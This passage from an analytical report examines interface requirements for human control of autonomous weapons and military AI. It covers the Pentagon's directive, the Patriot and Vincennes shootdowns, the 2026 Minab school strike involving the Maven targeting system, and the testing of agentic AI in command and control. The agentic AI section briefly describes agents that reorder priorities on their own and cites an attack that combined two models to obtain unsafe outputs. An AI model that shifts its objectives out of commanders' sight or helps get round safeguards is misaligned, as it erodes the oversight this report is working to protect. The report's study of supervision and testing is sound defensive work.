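| Use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain | Transparency | Audits after the event |
| Allow engineers to reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways | Agility, but only at Minimal | How fast the engineers work |

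Hooper and colleagues would class "transparent feedback on system status" as observability, because status is what the system is doing, not why. A developer who knew only their vocabulary might think the phrase requires the display to explain the system's reasons, and so build the wrong display.

Only the duty on auditing and explaining concerns the software's reasons. Scharre (2023) points out that this duty was new in 2023 and that deep learning systems, which spread after the directive's first version, are often hard to explain. But "relevant personnel" could mean engineers or investigators rather than operators. The directive does not expressly require the display to tell an operator, at the moment of decision, why the software picked a target. It also does not expressly require a way to move the weapon from one target to another, since a working off switch satisfies the wording on deactivation.

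Several duties match none of the four descriptors. The armed services have to train operators, protect the system against tampering and cyberattack, test it under realistic conditions and have lawyers review it. A weapon could reach the top level on all four descriptors and still fall short on one or more of these duties.

Besides these specific duties, the directive sets a general one, that the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* rejects the common reading that a person must approve every shot. It quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who took that view in 2021, and replies, "He is simply wrong." Human Rights Watch (2023) sees similar shortcomings in the old and new versions of the directive. It notes that the new definition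 of an autonomous weapon drops "human" before "operator", but this probably makes little practical difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, they check that the interface meets the requirements above. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons from review, including those that defend bases and crewed vessels against very fast or very numerous attacks. The interface requirements still apply to these weapons, but a programme office can judge compliance without the three officials. These weapons also leave operators the least time to think, and two earlier defensive systems of this kind have shot down friendly or civilian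 aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them in software and can fire at those it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three airmen aboard the two aircraft.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes displays that were confusing and at times incorrect. Operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution. They also lacked training in what Puscas, quoting earlier research, calls a "management-by-exception system", in which the software acts unless a person objects. Puscas treats the two shootdowns as one incident, so the 10 seconds may not apply to both.

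The British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado put the crew's decision time at about a minute. It found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it identified several causes that lay outside the interface:

- The criteria for classifying a track as a missile were too broad for the threats in Iraq.
- The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly.
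- The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.
- Firing doctrine and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence on the strength of the classification.
- The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

These cases expose a gap in the observability descriptor. A crew that reads "anti-radiation missile" on the screen can see accurately how the agent has classified an object, even when that classification is wrong. A perfect observability rating would not have protected the Tornado, and a very clear display might have led an operator to trust it and fire sooner.

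Transparency could have helped more. If the display had listed the evidence for the classification beside the evidence against it, such as a speed or height more typical of a jet, an operator would have had something to check. That might have been possible in a minute but probably not in 10 seconds, especially if it meant calling a neighbouring unit by radio.

Directability was high for stopping an engagement and close to zero for other decisions. The operator could not tighten the classification criteria or reload the missing identification codes in those seconds, so someone had to do that beforehand.

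The missing practice with false alarms matters because friendly aircraft usually far outnumber hostile missiles. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights and 5 hostile missiles pass a battery, and the software detects every missile but mislabels only 1% of the friendly flights as missiles. It raises 15 alarms, 10 of them for friendly aircraft. A crew that has trained only on real attacks will expect nearly every alarm to be genuine. A display could show the crew how many recent alarms proved false, but they would still need training to act on that figure.

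An engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, whom Puscas cites, concluded from experience with such systems that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system". On this view, the operators formally had a veto but lacked the knowledge and time to use it. A designer who rated the system's directability from its controls alone would have missed that limitation.

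The display was more to blame in 1988, when the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 using its Aegis combat system. Puscas attributes the mistaken identification to a poorly designed interface, which gave the controllers the impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. The crew then trusted Aegis too much to challenge the identification. An arrow beside each aircraft to show whether it is climbing or descending would be a small change. It would spare a crew under stress from comparing successive altitude figures, but it would not correct their excessive trust in the system.

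### The UN institute's study of interfaces

Puscas reviewed research on automation in weapons and cars, and interviewed eight experts. She starts from three practical kinds of control identified by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Militaries can limit the weapon itself (for example, the types of target it may attack), limit where they use it, or make sure a person can supervise it during use. Interfaces mostly support supervision, and they matter most when the other two controls fail or events make the plan out of date.

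Puscas proposes observability, predictability and directability as the basic requirements for the interface of an autonomous weapon. The three terms come from Johnson and colleagues, and Matthew Johnson was one of the study's eight interviewees, so the proposal is not independent support for coactive design. The study shows that the ideas have reached people who advise governments, but it does not test them.

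The study's main warning is that people are poorly suited to supervising automation because they cannot watch a screen for hours and stay ready to intervene, especially when the system rarely fails. Designers have suggested asking operators to search for particular objects, or prompting them with messages to check the system's status. One interviewee, Mica Endsley, thought that operators needed meaningful work throughout instead. An operator who answers a prompt every ten minutes has shown that they are awake, but one who has spent the past hour choosing search areas also knows what is in them.

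Puscas is also sceptical of interfaces that are merely simple. A cleaner screen can hide a system's complexity without reducing it, so the operator understands less but feels more confident. A design team could make this mistake if it reads "readily understandable", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive, as a request for fewer symbols and larger type.

Adding explanations has its own problems. Puscas describes a display that reports an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks whether that is enough to attack and what the other 13% means. If the figure is accurate and a commander approves 100 such targets, about 13 of them will not be legitimate. The commander can't tell from the figure whether those 13 are empty sheds or occupied houses, and needs that information more than a more precise percentage. The display could list the most likely alternatives, as in "87% military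 store, 9% farm building, 4% unknown", but the team would first have to show that the software can tell them apart.

Some weapons may continue to learn after delivery, which makes it harder to train their operators. An operator trains on one version but uses another in the field, where the system has learned from different surroundings. A descriptor rating also applies only to the version the team rated, so they have to repeat it if the software changes. The interface should show operators what has changed since their last training session.

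### Whether a good interface can secure meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments say they want to preserve "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to refer to control over critical decisions in the use of lethal force. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) examined its strengths and weaknesses as a way of framing the debate. Puscas notes that the theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities remain, and that states broadly agree on keeping some human control but disagree about which weapons to ban.

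In a 2019 statement, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) argued that recent work on human control could help people design interfaces for controlling weapons in full compliance with international law. It proposed starting with what the operator must do when attacking a target and designing the weapon around that. This resembles interdependence analysis, except that the law determines what goes in the first column of the table.

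The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more cautious. It says that to have control, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. It also warns that supervision is "not a panacea", because people defer to machines, lose track of events and feel less responsible for what happens at a distance.

Of the three conditions, an interface can supply the means through a working control, and it can contribute to awareness if the system's data are right. It can do least about time, because once a weapon acts faster than a person can respond, a better screen saves perhaps a second or two. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* therefore suggests that militaries may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed, and argues that earlier human input cannot substitute for control during use.

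The two sides disagree about that last claim. According to the chair's summary of the UN discussions, effective control need not mean direct manual control, and may come from limits on the weapon and where it operates. On that view, a commander who restricts a defensive system to one stretch of sea for one hour has exercised control, even if nobody could stop an individual shot. On the stricter view, those restrictions make an unlawful shot less likely but don't amount to control.

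The stricter view is hard to apply when a missile arrives in 15 seconds, because a person cannot react in time and a crew forbidden to use automatic defences might die. The looser view relies on limits set in advance from what the commander knows at the time, and a fishing boat may enter the area ten minutes later. A reasonable rule would depend on the type of target. Automatic fire at incoming missiles over open water, within tight limits, is easier to justify than automatic fire at vehicles or buildings, where a person usually has more time to decide and the risk to civilians is greater.

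Designers cannot settle this dispute, but they can rule out a false answer by testing the veto with trained crews. The results would be better evidence of meaningful control than the presence of a veto button. If operators reject fewer than half of the wrong engagements in the time available, nobody should count the veto as meaningful control.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile struck a primary school in the city of Minab, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people were killed, more than 100 of them under 12. Later press reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

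The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven combines radar, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes how to carry out the attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first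 24 hours of the war.

Maven is therefore a decision aid. It does not fire weapons, and according to accounts so far, people approved the strikes. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so its interface requirements probably do not apply to Maven. This boundary is awkward because the directive counts finding and prioritising targets as a semi-autonomous function when a weapon does it. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. One can accept that comparison and still distinguish Maven from a semi-autonomous weapon, because an off switch on the missile would not have corrected the target list.

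Press reports attribute the strike mainly to old intelligence. According to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed years earlier that the site had changed and flagged it in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems were not connected. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report that also relays US coverage, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and that the analyst had recorded the change in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database.

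The same Chinese report says that Pentagon investigators also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the unreleased review also lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm as a cause. These reports appeared within about a day of each other and draw at least partly on the same US coverage, so they do not independently confirm each other.

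A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who hold people responsible, and O'Connor reports that former officials said the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended.

Accounts also conflict on the role of the language model inside Maven. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets.

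The main accounts can all be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check that nobody designed it to make. If the reports about Central Command are right, staff and supplier held different beliefs about who was checking the age of the intelligence. Hooper and colleagues wanted to prevent this kind of misunderstanding between developers and designers. The directive's example about showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system addresses the problem directly. A line on the targeting screen reading "This system does not check whether intelligence is current" would also address it, but none of the four descriptors would have prompted a team to add that line.

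The Pentagon had not published its own account of the school strike by 26 November 2026, so the causes described here are based on what unnamed officials have said. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began in March 2026. That month, The New York Times (2026) quoted people briefed on the inquiry who could not yet say why the military had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. In July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the results. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that the report was nearly finished but would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

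### What showing the age of the data could have changed

Semafor notes that anyone who reviewed the site using only old data would have had few grounds to question its military use. A date on the target record could have prompted them to question it and to order a comparison of old and new satellite images. Semafor describes that comparison as an available check, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

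For a strike decision, the label has to show when an analyst last judged what the building was for, as in "Building use last checked 10 years ago". A target record can also carry the date of the image and the date somebody last edited the entry. If a clerk corrects the coordinates in January 2026, the edit date is recent, but the judgement may be ten years old.

A record's age is also more useful if the display converts it into the chance that the record is wrong. Suppose 2% of buildings near military bases change their use each year. After one year, 2% of the records would be wrong, and after eight years about 15% would be (1 − 0.98⁸). A commander who would accept a 2% risk might well refuse a 15% risk. The 2% rate is invented, but an intelligence agency could estimate the real one by rechecking a sample of old records.

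Checking every target might have taken less time than the pace of the war suggests. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. But if comparing the images for one site takes half an hour, a thousand sites take 500 hours, which 13 analysts could complete in a 40-hour week before the war. This estimate applies only to fixed targets that planners knew about in advance, which included the Minab site.

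A label alone could easily have failed. If 700 of the 1,000 records were more than five years old and 10 of those buildings had changed use, staff would see 70 warnings for every real problem and might soon ignore them. The Air Force's fading sensor symbols, which also showed age, brought no measurable benefit. A warning would be more useful if it combined age with another sign of trouble, such as a school on a public map within 200 metres. The software could also hold such a target until somebody enters the date of a new check, since a hold is harder to overlook than a coloured label. But under pressure, staff might enter a date without looking at a new image, just as operators in the transparency experiments accepted wrong advice even though the evidence was on the screen.

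Nobody could have learned from the date that the building was a school. The analyst's 2019 note contained that kind of information, but Maven could not display it because it was held in a system that Maven could not read. Somebody had to connect the two databases or give analysts a way to mark the target record itself. If the Pentagon had cut the staff assigned to look for civilians near targets, as the press reports say, there might have been nobody assigned to respond to a warning even if one had appeared.

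## How reliable the ratings are and what they leave out

Hooper and colleagues do not promise that two people would give the same agent the same level, which matters if a team plans to write levels into a design record. They write that the taxonomy is neither comprehensive nor truly objective, because a rater's bias, knowledge and experience may affect how the rater interprets the levels. They call the levels "initial thoughts" and planned to use the descriptors in their own projects before deciding what to revise.

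There seems to be no published revision, and no published study that tested the ratings or used them on a later project, though the laboratory's own reports may contain one. Other researchers have since proposed new vocabularies. University of Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) describes a taxonomy that covers the team instead of the agent, with attributes such as who leads, who communicates with whom and how long the team lasts. Measurements also vary. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues, in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, report that many developers use their own test plans and measures, which makes findings difficult to compare.

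### Where one scale mixes two questions

The directability scale combines how many of an agent's functions the operator can change with how directly they can change them. Limited means that the operator can control some of the outputs. Moderate means that they can get the results they want, but only indirectly. Suppose the operator of a delivery drone has these controls:

| Function | What the operator can do | Directability |
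|---|---|---|
| Destination | Click on the map | Complete |
| Cruising height | Type in a height | Complete |
| Route | Mark no-fly zones until the planner picks the right one | Moderate |
| Landing spot | Nothing | None |

As a whole, this drone would probably be rated Limited, because the operator controls only some of its outputs. A second drone that required a workaround for all four functions would be rated Moderate, one level higher. Its operator would gain some control over the landing spot but lose the direct controls for destination and height, and many operators would prefer the first drone.

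Rating each function separately removes this problem. The number of rows shows how many functions the operator can change, and the level only has to record how directly the operator can change each one. Separate ratings also help a designer more than an overall rating, because the table shows that the landing spot needs work.

The agility scale has a similar flaw. An agent is Limited if it handles only very specific changes and Moderate if it handles changes inconsistently, so the two levels measure different things. A planner that always handles road closures but nothing else is Limited, while one that handles closures, floods and traffic except after dark is Moderate. The team can avoid this confusion by listing the types of change and recording how consistently the agent handles each.

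The observability and transparency scales also overlap. The definition of Minimal transparency requires that the operator cannot observe the agent's state at all. If the operator can see some of the agent's state but has only a vague idea of its reasons, the rater cannot choose Minimal and has to choose a level that fits less well.

Even Hooper and colleagues confused observability with transparency when they based the route planner's observability rating on its simple measure of distance, which belongs under transparency. Better evidence would be whether an operator can work out the vehicle's position and planned route by watching it. Since the route appears on the map, a rater who followed the definition might well have chosen Complete. Raters new to the scales will probably make similar mistakes. One easy precaution is to write a sentence of evidence beside each level and have a colleague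 check that it concerns the right descriptor.

### Measuring whether raters agree

A team can measure how much its members agree. Suppose a developer and a designer independently rate the directability of the same 20 functions and choose the same level for 12. They agree on 60% of the functions, but some of that agreement would be due to chance. If each of them used None, Minimal, Limited and Moderate five times and never used Complete, random ratings in those proportions would agree 25% of the time (4 × 0.25 × 0.25).

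Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the two raters reached slightly less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If a designer relied on this developer's levels, two in every five functions would have a level the designer would not have chosen.

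The estimate is rough because it is based on only twenty functions. The true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.75, and even 100 functions would narrow that range only to about 0.34 to 0.59.

Unweighted kappa also counts every disagreement equally, although one between Limited and Moderate matters less than one between None and Moderate. A weighted version compares the average gap between the raters with the gap expected by chance, which here is 1.25 levels. If all eight disagreements were by one level, the average gap would be 0.4 and weighted kappa would be 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.68. If all eight were between None and Moderate, the average gap would be 1.2 and weighted kappa would be only 0.04. Unweighted kappa would be 0.47 in both cases, so it would not reveal the serious misunderstanding between the raters in the second.

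The taxonomy is meant to help developers and designers understand each other, so the most useful comparison is between the two professions' ratings. If ratings agree closely within each profession but not between them, developers and designers are still using the same words for different things.

### A measurable test for each descriptor

Raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if both accept a developer's assurance that the agent shows its complete state. A test with operators is better evidence than agreement between raters. Archibald and colleagues base their work on a definition from a draft engineering standard, IEEE P7001, that requires transparency to be measurable and testable. The definition also requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the agent's behaviour and meaningful to the person who receives it. The five levels of transparency do not mention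 honesty, so an agent could rate well while giving convincing but false reasons.

The team could use a test like the following for each descriptor. Predictability has its own row because it is better to record it separately from transparency.

| Property | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Pause a simulation without warning and ask what the agent has done, is doing and will do next | Correct answers within a time limit |
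| Transparency | Show a decision, change one input and ask what the agent will decide now | Answers that match what the agent then does |
| Predictability | Ask for the agent's next action during normal operation | Correct predictions |
| Directability | Ask the operator to get a particular result, such as an approach from the north | Results achieved, and the time and steps each one took |
| Agility | Close a road or disable a sensor | Effective responses before the deadline |

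Observability is about what operators can find out, and the test measures this if the display stays on during the questions. If the display is off, the test measures what they had already noticed, which depends more on their attention.

Predictions also need to be corrected for lucky guesses, and the kappa formula works here too. An operator who picks the right action out of four equally likely ones 60% of the time has a corrected score of 0.47. But if a truck drives straight at 90% of junctions, anyone can be right 90% of the time by always predicting that it will. The team should therefore ask mostly about junctions where the truck might turn.

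The directability test should also check whether the change lasts. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a "tug-of-war" in which a person and a machine carry out competing plans. Its example is the loss of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. On both flights, an automatic system wrongly calculated that the nose was too high and pushed it down while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. A test that counted only whether the pilots could raise the nose might have recorded a success each time they did, even though the system then lowered it again.

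A small test can also give too much confidence in an agent's agility. If an agent recovers in time from all 30 changes in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. That rate may be acceptable for a supply truck but not for software that keeps aircraft apart.

These tests measure the agent, the interface and the operator together, whereas the descriptors are supposed to rate only the agent. *A metric taxonomy for supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* similarly notes that how well a vehicle performs does not show how well its operator performs, or the reverse. To find the source of a poor result, an engineer can repeat the test using the agent's raw data and commands. For example, if operators cannot get the drone to approach from the north, the interface needs work if the engineer can do it, and the agent needs work if the engineer can't either.

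The design record can include the results alongside a level or instead of one. A result such as "Operators answered 34 of 40 questions correctly within ten seconds" is less open to interpretation than a rating of "Moderate".

### Whether agility and directability cost observability and transparency

The same tests could check a claim that Hooper and colleagues make without measuring it. They write that developers often emphasise agility and directability and neglect the observability and transparency that operators need in order to trust the system. They add that developers who maximise observability and transparency, to make an agent easier to verify, often sacrifice the other two. Their own examples give the claim mixed support:

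| Agent | Agility | Directability | Observability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner, stored routes | None | None | Moderate | Complete |
| Route planner, routes on demand | Limited | Complete for stops, Limited for roads to avoid | Moderate | Complete |
| Sense-and-avoid agent | High | Minimal | Limited | Moderate |

The sense-and-avoid agent is more agile than either planner and less observable and transparent, consistent with the claim. But it does a different job, which may explain these differences, and it is barely directable.

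The two versions of the route planner make a fairer comparison because they do the same job. The second version gained agility and directability without the loss, which shows that developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off, although one simple planner is not enough to disprove the claim that it often occurs.

The claim could be true for either of two reasons. Developers may neglect displays because they run out of time or never think about them, and Hooper and colleagues' wording suggests they mostly meant this. Or the agent may become harder to follow as it takes more into account. For example, if a truck switches routes only when the saving is worthwhile, its choice depends on its earlier plan, so an operator has more to keep track of. A designer can prevent the loss by asking for the right information early if neglect is the cause, but if the cause is technical, the team may have to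 choose between an agent that takes more into account and one that is easier to follow.

To tell the two apart, a team could test operators before a change to the agent, after it with the old display, and again with a display that shows what the agent now takes into account. If the scores fall and then recover, the display was the problem. If they fall and stay low, the change probably did make the agent harder to understand. The team should use test scores rather than levels, because the overlap between the observability and transparency scales could itself create a pattern in the levels.

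### What other lists add

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) lists low "observability, predictability, directability, and auditability" as one of six barriers to trust in autonomous systems. It cites Johnson and colleagues' work on coactive design for the first three, so the overlap is not independent evidence that those three are the right ones.

Predictability matters to the Board because a machine that shows its current state may still give its teammates too little information to anticipate what it will do. An interface could show the agent's next step and what would change it, such as "Turns north at the bridge unless the river gauge passes 2 metres".

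Auditability means that the machine can keep and communicate an understandable, unalterable record of the reasoning behind its decisions and actions. The four descriptors concern what an operator can learn or do during use, so an agent could rate well on all of them without keeping any record. Investigators need a history view in the interface, and the record should include what the agent did and what was on the operator's screen at the time. A language model's account of its own reasoning may be false, so the record should also include the data it retrieved and the commands it issued.

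Several of the Board's other barriers would change the interface too:

- A machine may not know when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. The display should warn the operator when this happens, and the developers have to give the agent a way to detect it.
- People and machines may pursue different goals. In many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew had one goal, such as staying on the approach path, while the flight computer had another, such as abandoning the landing. The display should state the agent's current goal and draw attention to any change.
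- A machine that learns may no longer behave as its operator expects. The Board suggests giving human teammates its training history, much as a service record and rank tell soldiers what to expect of a colleague.

The Board also lists machines that sense and reason differently from people. If a robot detects obstacles by laser while its operator watches a camera, the robot may stop for a reason the operator can't see on the screen. Marking the laser's detections on the camera image would help the operator understand why it stopped.

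MITRE's guide to human-machine teaming, by McDermott and colleagues, adds two properties that the four descriptors lack. One is that an agent should direct people's attention to critical information as soon as it becomes relevant. A fully observable agent can still fail to do this. If a robot reports its tilt but the display shows it only when the operator selects that robot, the operator may not learn of the problem until the robot has fallen over. The interface needs automatic alerts, ranked by urgency.

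In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' example of a drone system for emergency response, alerts can depend on the state of the mission and the user's role. They also suggest that a machine might change the type and frequency of its alerts when the operator's responses slow down. That could help a busy operator, but if the machine holds back some alerts, the operator needs to know, or they may assume that nothing is wrong.

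McDermott and colleagues also want operators to have calibrated trust, which means being able to judge when and how much to trust the agent. They recommend displaying the agent's sources, the limits of its effectiveness and the uncertainty involved. Calibrated trust is hard to use as a rating of the agent because it also depends on the operator. A team can measure it by counting how often operators accept good advice and reject bad advice.

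McDermott and colleagues' "observability" also includes insight into the calculations behind a recommendation, which Hooper and colleagues would call transparency.

### Agentic AI in command and control

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence in such agents current test methods can justify. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, including that a system's behaviour changes only when someone changes its software. They also described seven properties of agentic AI that weaken those assumptions.

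Richard and colleagues wrote the list for testers, but each property also affects what an operator needs. The problems in this table come mostly from their fictional scenarios, and the interface changes are possible responses to those problems.

| Property | Possible problem | Change to the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | A relieving officer inherits a picture that mixes sightings with the agent's guesses | Mark each item as observed or inferred, with its date, and let the officer correct it |
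| Flexible objectives | The agent reorders priorities, and the commander cannot tell whether it has new intelligence or has misunderstood the orders | Show the old and new priorities and what triggered the change, with a way to restore the old ones |
| Expanding integration | The agent gains access to tools and databases that nobody tested it with | List its current connections and flag any added since the last test |
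| Open-ended actions | The agent proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack as if it were a routine transfer | Let commanders define protected units and times, and hold any proposal that affects them |
| Proactive information seeking | The agent chooses which sensors to query, so it may create gaps in its own picture | Show when the agent last checked each area and which sources it skipped |
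| Accumulated variation | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and get different plans | Run the problem several times and show where the plans differ |
| Delegation to other agents | Plans for supplies and strikes each make sense but assume different unit positions | Compare the assumptions behind each plan and flag conflicts |

Some of these changes extend the four descriptors. Marking inferences makes the agent more transparent, and restoring old priorities makes it more directable. Other changes deal with information that isn't included in any level, such as which tools the agent had when the team rated it.

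Persistent memory can also make a rating out of date even when the software hasn't changed. Richard and colleagues describe one way to detect this, which is to keep a frozen copy of the system as tested, regularly give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its behaviour with that of the system in use. A team could repeat the operator tests whenever the two differ by more than an agreed amount, but Richard and colleagues name the choice of that threshold as a main unresolved issue.

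Variation between runs makes a single test less informative. If each step of a task has a 2% chance of differing from the previous run, two runs of 30 steps will match throughout only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), even if the steps are independent, which they usually are not because each step affects the next. An operator may therefore predict one run correctly and the next one wrongly without having misunderstood anything.

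Ratings of individual agents may also be a poor guide to how a group of them behaves. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a command system, but it is a good reason to test the group as well as its members.

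One of the eight assumptions, which Richard and colleagues call supervisability, is that a human operator can control the system. The operator needs an accurate understanding of the system and enough awareness, authority and time to intervene. The four descriptors are meant to support something close to this, but supervisability also depends on how many agents one person supervises and how quickly decisions arrive. Richard and colleagues explain why agentic AI makes it harder to achieve, but they do not assess how to test it because that requires experiments with people, which were outside their review.

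The other conclusions are also mostly inferred from published documents, largely American, British and NATO ones, rather than from tests of working systems. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

They do warn against using approval rates as evidence of good supervision, and recommend measuring how often operators reject proposals and recording why. The approval rate rises when an agent becomes more reliable, but also when operators approve its proposals out of habit. A team could learn more by planting bad proposals in a training exercise. Operators who approve 98% of all proposals but reject 18 of 20 planted ones are probably still checking. If they reject only 3, the agent is in effect making the decisions, whatever its directability rating.
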